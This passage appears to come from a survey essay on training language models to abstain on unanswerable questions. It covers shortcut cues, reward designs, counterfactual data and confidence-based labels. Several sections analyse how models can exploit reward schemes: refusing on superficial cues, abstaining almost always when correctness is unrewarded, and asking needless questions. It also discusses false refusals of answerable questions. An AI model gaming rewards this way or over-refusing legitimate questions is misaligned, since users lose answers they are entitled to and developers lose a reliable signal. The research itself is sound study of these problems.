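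Kazei applied this rule to 784 factual questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only about 2 percentage points better than the best baseline at predicting whether an answer would be correct, a difference within the noise. When the model didn't know the answer, a probe was 7.4 points better than predictions from the text at telling whether it would refuse or make something up. That margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is too small to count. Even with no real signal, the rule slightly favours the probe, because Kazei picks the best of up to 29 layers but of only four baselines.

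Meeting this threshold doesn't show that a model refuses for good reasons. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly every such question names a year. The probe may have detected refusals that the year helped trigger. Comparing only questions about recent events raised the margin to 9.6 points, so the year can't fully explain the result.

Baselines can also confirm that a signal is real. On two other sets of factual questions, Kazei found that a probe of Llama's internal state predicted correct answers 21 to 25 points better than a baseline using the text. Across all three sets, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when it was tested on a different set from the one it was trained on.

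### When a second dataset helps

Researchers often check for shortcuts by testing a model on a dataset from another source. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined how well this works for reading-comprehension models trained on SQuAD. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets, and separately by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut would answer correctly and those it wouldn't, then compared the model's accuracy on the two groups.

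Kendall's τ measures agreement between the rankings, from 1 when two rankings agree completely to 0 when they are unrelated. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy on questions where shortcuts fail, for a RoBERTa model trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance on shortcuts after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
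| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower agreement for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.81 and 0.76.)

A τ of 0.87 means that the two rankings put about 93% of pairs of models in the same order. For Natural Questions, the figure was about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance and much lower than for ordinary test questions from SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to unusual formatting, because a model's score may depend mostly on how well it handles the format.

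The study also found that the datasets share many shortcuts, so relying on one can even raise a model's score on new data. TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing shortcuts but among the worst to train on. The study covers few models and only already known shortcuts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

None of these tests involved abstention, but the result is a reason for caution about the evidence from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries. Training with AGent's mismatched passages seemed to help on that dataset, but a better score there may reveal little about whether a model has stopped using shortcuts.

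Their way of splitting questions could also help study abstention. A researcher could sort answerable natural questions by whether they contain a suspected cue, such as a vague quantity that doesn't affect the answer, and compare the false refusal rates. This requires no new questions and keeps the wording natural. But questions with vague quantities may also be harder or less clear than the rest, so the researcher would still need to confirm that the cue caused any difference by adding it to questions that lack it.

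## Can training be designed so that the shortcut does not pay?

A developer can test a dataset for misleading cues and remove the ones that turn up, but others will probably remain. The developer can also design the training so that a model gets less reward for relying on a cue than for working out what is wrong with a question. The plain reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, the study that introduced SUM, gives 1 point for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem, whether the model noticed the missing number or just an oddly placed "several".

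### Paying extra for naming the gap

*Abstain-R1* splits the reward for unanswerable problems into two parts. A model gets 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also says correctly what is missing. For example, one problem gives cos(arctan(*x*)) = *x* for some positive number *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A model that abstains gets 1 if it points out that *y* is undefined, but only 0.3 if it gives a different reason. A small language model judges each explanation by comparing it with a reference. On answerable problems, a correct answer gets 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.

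We can work out what this does to a shortcut in the same way as for the plain reward. Let *u* be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, *c* the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable, and *k* the chance that the judge accepts its explanation if it isn't. Abstaining earns *u*(0.3 + 0.7*k*) − (1 − *u*) on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*)*c*. Abstaining therefore pays when

*u* / (1 − *u*) > (1 + *c*) / (0.3 + 0.7*k*).

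About 30% of the training problems are unanswerable, so without any cue the odds that a problem is unanswerable are 3 to 7. The table shows how many times more common a cue must be in unanswerable problems than in answerable ones for refusing to earn a higher expected reward than answering when the cue is present. Its values are calculated assuming the model would solve half of the answerable problems.

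| Reward | Model can name the gap | Model can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for abstaining | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 for abstaining, −1 for a false refusal | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 for abstaining, 0.7 for the explanation | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.7, −1 for a false refusal | 3.5 | 11.7 |

Under the full reward, a model that can't identify what is missing no longer gains by refusing on weak cues. It still gains by refusing on strong ones, such as the word "several" in the invented example, which has a ratio of 18. But it earns only 0.3 for each correct refusal it can't explain, and it could more than triple that by learning to identify what is missing.

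Some cues also show where the gap is. If a program always replaces a number with "several", a model can get the full reward by flagging the quantity of whatever noun comes next as missing ("The number of trays is missing"). When Ana buys three umbrellas after several days of rain, the same model would flag the number of days, even if the question doesn't depend on it. The reward should work better against cues that reveal an edit but not its location, such as length or an elaborate style.

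*Abstain-R1* trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate about 4,600 responses written by DeepSeek-V3, then applies reinforcement learning on SUM. The main test has about 2,900 questions from SUM's test set and from the same parts of AbstentionBench as the imitation examples. The table gives percentages. "Explained" means that the model abstained on an unanswerable question and correctly said why.

| Training | Refusal rate | Explained | False refusal rate | Correct on answerable |
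|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Imitation only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 53.3 |
| Both, no reward for explaining | 64.5 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Both, no penalty for false refusals | 82.4 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| Both, full reward | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

The full training raised the small model's refusal rate by 59 percentage points and its false refusal rate by less than 2. The reward for explaining seems to have contributed little to this result. Adding it raised refusals by 3.6 points and false refusals by 3.2, so the model got no better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The share of correct refusals with a correct explanation rose only from 78% to 81%.

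Most of the model's ability to explain came from imitation. Without the imitation step, the model received the extra 0.7 reward so rarely that reinforcement learning had little to strengthen. The penalty for false refusals made a bigger difference, cutting them from 36.2% to 20.4%.

Since the training and test questions mostly come from the same sources, these results can't show whether the reward makes a model rely less on traces of editing. A better test is Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark that the model never saw in training. Refusals there rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and false refusals from 15.3% to 16.8%. The improvement is much smaller but harder to attribute to habits learned from SUM.

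### Asking instead of refusing

Tong and colleagues go further and reward a model most for asking the user for the missing information. A language model sorts each response to an unanswerable problem into one of five categories, which determine both the reward in training and the score in testing:

| Response | Reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing detail | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the missing detail | 0.6 | 75 |
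| Abstains | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 |
| Invents the detail without saying so | −1.0 | 0 |

Olivia's maths contest shows why the second response can be useful. If a right answer earns *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, she got (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*) problems right. Anyone who knows the point values can then calculate the number.

The next table compares three versions of Qwen3-8B. The first three result columns give average scores on unanswerable problems, and the last two give accuracy on answerable ones. The "own test" is Tong and colleagues' set of 274 problems.

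| Training | Own test | UMWP | SUM | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable problems only | 8.66 | 8.84 | 9.41 | 93.85 | 64.58 |
| Plain reward for "I don't know" | 48.72 | 45.74 | 42.95 | 88.02 | 63.33 |
| Five-level reward | 51.73 | 51.50 | 46.91 | 91.50 | 64.16 |

The scoring favours the new method. A model that always abstained, as the plain reward trains it to do, would score exactly 50 on every unanswerable test, so 48.72 is close to the most such a model could achieve. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they use the same categories for both the reward and the score. When they invited the models to say "I don't know" and counted only refusals, the models trained with the plain reward did better, with 95.2% against 91.3% on UMWP and 91.2% against 84.9% on SUM.

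The five-level reward may have made the responses more helpful, but a score of 51.50 is barely above what a model would score by always abstaining. The model can't have asked for the missing detail most of the time unless it also invented details nearly as often. More likely, it still usually just abstained.

Accuracy on GSM8K doesn't depend on the scoring categories. The plain reward lowered it by 5.8 points and the five-level reward by 2.4. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the plain reward lowered it by 0.9 points and the five-level reward by 2.7, so the five-level reward isn't consistently better.

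The new reward could also encourage needless questions. Suppose a model earns 1 for the right answer to an answerable problem and 0 for any other response to it. If 30% of problems are unanswerable, asking for a missing detail earns 0.3 on average, while answering earns 0.7*c* − 0.3, where *c* is the model's chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. A model with no cue to which problems are unanswerable would therefore maximize its reward by asking for more information whenever *c* is below about 86%.

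The trained model didn't do this, since its accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly changed. It must have distinguished the two kinds of problem, but it may have done so partly by style, because a language model had rewritten only the unanswerable training problems. AIME and GSM8K problems keep their original wording, so a model that reacted to rewritten prose would do well on them. The results on UMWP and SUM are some evidence against this explanation, because other researchers made those problems with different methods.

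Tong and colleagues also compared training on three kinds of missing-information problem, using the same amount of data for each. Training on their own data gave a score of 51.73 on their test, and training on SUM gave 47.35. This narrow lead means little, because their training and test problems came from the same procedure. Training on problems in the style of TreeCut, which removes one link from a chain of dependencies, gave only 15.41, only slightly above the 8.66 from training on answerable problems alone. Training on one kind of missing information therefore did little for another, even though both were maths problems.

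All the unanswerable problems in these comparisons are constructed. Tong and colleagues write that their edits may not capture the messier gaps in real users' questions.

### Editing in both directions

A developer can instead change the training data so that a cue no longer predicts the label. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly in natural language inference. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to edit SNLI's sentence pairs just enough to change their labels. One premise describes an older man with glasses, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which follows from the premise.

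Each of about 1,670 training pairs got four edited versions, two with a new hypothesis and two with a new premise. Changing the premise is especially useful because the same hypothesis then appears with all three labels, so a model can't infer the label from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% when trained on the same number of original and edited pairs. Trained on edited pairs alone, it scored 32.4%, slightly below the 34.7% from always choosing the most common label.

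The edited data also changed how BERT used the premise when it saw both sentences. These are its accuracies after training on 8,300 pairs:

| Training data | Ordinary pairs | Edited hypotheses | Edited premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 77.8% | 66.1% | 44.6% |
| Original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 69.6% | 64.6% |

More ordinary training data did not substitute for edited examples. After training on 500,000 ordinary pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on ordinary pairs but only 54.3% on pairs with edited premises.

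However, workers had edited the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested RoBERTa on the unedited MultiNLI dataset. Adding edited pairs to the 1,700 original pairs improved results, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs.

RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited data than after training on the 1,700 originals. The test added the phrase "and false is not true" to the end of hypotheses, which introduces a negation without changing the right label. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction.

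One likely reason for the disappointing results is that small edits add little variety. The edited training set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size. Another possible reason is that MultiNLI, the test set, shares some of SNLI's cues, so a model that stops using them loses points.

Results on film reviews were better. Kaushik and colleagues had workers turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. Training with these edits raised BERT's accuracy by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with training on the same number of ordinary reviews. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more natural edits to reviews. These also improved results on new kinds of text and in some settings worked better than the hand-made edits.

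In the review experiment, BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even careful human editing left traces. The traces probably did little harm, because workers had edited reviews in both directions and the traces didn't reveal the label. This matters for abstention training because the traces in SUM and in Tong and colleagues' data do reveal the label.

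A developer could fix this by also making edits that leave a question answerable, or that repair one that wasn't:

| Original | Edit | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. How many rolls are there? | "6" becomes "several" | Ask how many trays |
| The same problem | "6" becomes "9" | 108 |
| My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her? | Add "She weighs 20 kg" | 100 mg |

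Using the same language model for all three kinds of edit would also give them a similar style. *RefusalBench* already includes edits that leave a question answerable, but it uses them to test models rather than train them. For questions with passages, a developer could train on pairs like those Kamiński and colleagues made from MuSiQue, where only the passages can contain a cue.

### Reweighting the data and adding natural questions

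Kaushik and colleagues spent more than $10,000 on editing a few thousand texts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) instead leave the data unchanged and give more weight to examples that go against the cues. They estimate the probability *p*(*l* | *h*) of each label *l* from the hypothesis *h* alone, then weight each premise-hypothesis pair by 1/*p*(*l* | *h*), with some smoothing to avoid extreme weights.

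In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 50 of 1,000 answerable ones contain the word "several". Among the 950 questions with the word, each unanswerable one gets a training weight of 950/900, or about 1.06, and each answerable one gets a weight of 950/50, or 19. Both groups then count as 950 questions. Once the questions without the word are weighted the same way, the word no longer predicts whether a question is answerable. Filtering could achieve the same balance, but it would keep only 300 of the 2,000 questions. Weighting keeps them all, but it makes the results depend heavily on a few unusual questions.

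Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the method with DIIN, trained on MultiNLI. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI, where MultiNLI's cues are misleading, but fell from 76.2% to 66.7% on MultiNLI. A developer who judged the method by MultiNLI alone would probably reject it.

The method needs a classifier that can detect the cues but can't do the task. In natural language inference, withholding the premise from the classifier ensures that it can't. For maths problems, a strong classifier might recognise that a number is missing, and the weights would then discourage the model from learning to recognise this too. A classifier that uses only word counts is safer, although it misses cues in sentence structure.

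Developers can also add natural questions to the training data, but a few of them will barely weaken a strong cue. Suppose "several" appears in 10% of natural questions, whether or not they have an answer. If a developer adds 200 natural questions, half of them unanswerable, to the 2,000 synthetic ones, the share of questions with "several" that are unanswerable falls only from 94.7% to 93.8%. Even with 2,000 natural questions, it would be 87%. The natural questions could still help, because the shortcut doesn't improve accuracy on them and the model needs another way to tell which ones are unanswerable. It might also learn the shortcut for synthetic questions and a separate rule for natural ones, which would be fine for users.

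### Taking the label from the model's own answers

If nobody edits the questions, editing can't leave any traces. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used ordinary questions with known answers and let the model's own mistakes decide the labels:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. The researchers compare each answer with the correct one and sort the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
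3. They write out the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it didn't.
4. They train the model on these texts.

This targets self-knowledge more directly than SUM does, because the same question can have different labels for different models. A model learns to be sure about "PGGB" if it can expand the abbreviation and unsure if it can't.

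Zhang and colleagues tested three models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on topics left out of training. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. For the largest model, R-Tuning beat ordinary finetuning by 77.3 to 64.1 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and by 77.4 to 67.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. For the two smaller models, it did worse in two of four comparisons. The trained models also refused 91% to 97% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, but Zhang and colleagues did not include its answerable ones.

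An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use a measure of confidence that changes as the model learns. The model answers each question ten times and says after each answer whether it is sure. A second model groups answers that have the same meaning, judged by whether they entail each other. An answer earns a point for "sure" if its group has at least five answers, and for "unsure" if the group is smaller.

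For example, if seven of the ten answers are "Paris" and three are different cities, the model should be sure when it says "Paris" and unsure when it names another city. An and Xu argue that this is more precise than giving all ten answers the same label based on how much they vary overall.

Correct answers earn an additional reward. When An and Xu removed this reward, the model abstained on almost every question, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and expressing uncertainty.

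An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel and tested it on three other sets of factual questions. The reliability score they report combines performance on questions the original model got right and questions it got wrong. R-Tuning scored 79.0 on ParaRel but 49.5 on TriviaQA, while the new method scored 74.3 and 70.8.

Their figures also allow rough estimates of how often each model refused, assuming that the trained models rarely gave right answers to questions the original had got wrong:

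| Test set | R-Tuning: refused if originally wrong | R-Tuning: refused if originally right | New reward: refused if originally wrong | New reward: refused if originally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 51% | 50% | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 56% | 68% | 34% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 81% | 71% | 46% | 14% |

On SciQ, the R-Tuning model refused questions it used to get right nearly as often as those it used to get wrong. It seems to have become more likely to refuse unfamiliar questions in general. The new reward produced fewer refusals of both kinds, and they were better targeted at questions the model used to get wrong. But on the real queries in Natural Questions, the model trained with it still refused about a third of the questions the original model had got right.

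A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. A model that repeats the same misconception ten times gets the full confidence reward for being sure of it, and the reward for correct answers adds no penalty for confident mistakes. The method can teach a model to recognise when it is guessing, but probably not when it has learned something false.

### Learning that whole topics are hard

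Labels taken from a model's own answers can still teach it a rule about the questions. Zhang and colleagues also gave their training questions to GPT-3.5 and measured how much its answers varied. In 13 of 15 comparisons, its answers varied more on the questions the smaller model had got wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that those questions are "intrinsically more difficult". If so, many of the labels reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

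ParaRel, which both methods used for training, seems especially prone to this shortcut, since Seo and colleagues could predict Llama 3 8B's errors on it fairly well from the questions alone. A model could therefore get much of the reward by learning which topics it tends to get wrong, which may not help with new topics. This could explain part of R-Tuning's poor results outside ParaRel, though a change in question format could also have contributed.

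A developer could balance the labels within each topic. If a model knows the birthplaces of 40 out of 200 historical figures, the training set could include those 40 figures and 40 whose birthplaces it doesn't know, so that the topic would not help predict the label. Each person's fame still would help. That information is also available to other models, but it is a better guide than the topic to what this model knows.

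To check how much a model learns about itself from abstention labels, researchers could train model A to abstain on the questions that model B got wrong. If A then recognises its own errors nearly as well as when it is trained on them directly, the training has mostly taught it which questions are hard. If A does much worse, the labels based on its own errors must have taught it something about itself.

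### Why the two kinds of ignorance need different responses

Asking the user for a missing detail and looking up a fact solve different problems. A search won't find how much chocolate Ruiz makes, while the question about the joke on Wikipedia's dragon page calls for a search because the user has nothing to clarify.

Rewards for naming a gap could make this confusion worse. Under Tong and colleagues' scheme, asking for a missing detail gets the highest reward on unanswerable problems, so training could teach a model to call a problem unanswerable when it simply can't solve it. Ren and colleagues found that models already do this. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Qwen3-235B had an F1 of 84.8 for reporting its own limits on maths problems in its ordinary mode, but its reasoning version scored 0, even though accuracy was about the same (78.9% and 80.0%).

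Ren and colleagues trained two smaller models to distinguish problems with missing information from problems too hard for them to solve. They had a language model rewrite some ordinary maths problems to leave out a condition and others to be extremely difficult. The right response was "data uncertain" for the first kind and "model uncertain" for the second. A correct answer or label scored 1, admitting defeat on a problem the model couldn't solve scored 0, and other errors scored −1. If a model has a chance *c* of solving an ordinary problem, answering scores 2*c* − 1 on average, so admitting defeat scores higher when *c* is below a half.

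The table gives F1 scores before and after training. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning, and the smaller one had no separate reasoning mode.

| Model | Test questions | Spotting flawed questions | Admitting its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Knowledge | 67.6 → 69.0 | 7.6 → 20.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 68.6 → 68.5 | 23.3 → 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Knowledge | 60.8 → 71.2 | 35.6 → 54.1 |
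| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 47.4 → 66.2 | 18.7 → 60.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly in all four cases. The gains on knowledge questions are encouraging because the models were trained only on maths, but here too they could have used style to distinguish some flawed questions from sound ones. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on answerable problems, its score for spotting flawed maths problems fell from 68.6 to 21.4.

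The training data have a similar weakness. A language model rewrote the problems labelled "model uncertain" to be extremely hard, so their style may reveal the label. The label is also the same for every model being trained. A developer could instead test the model on unedited problems and apply the label to those it fails. Edited problems would then be needed only to teach the model to notice missing information, because whether information is missing doesn't depend on the model.
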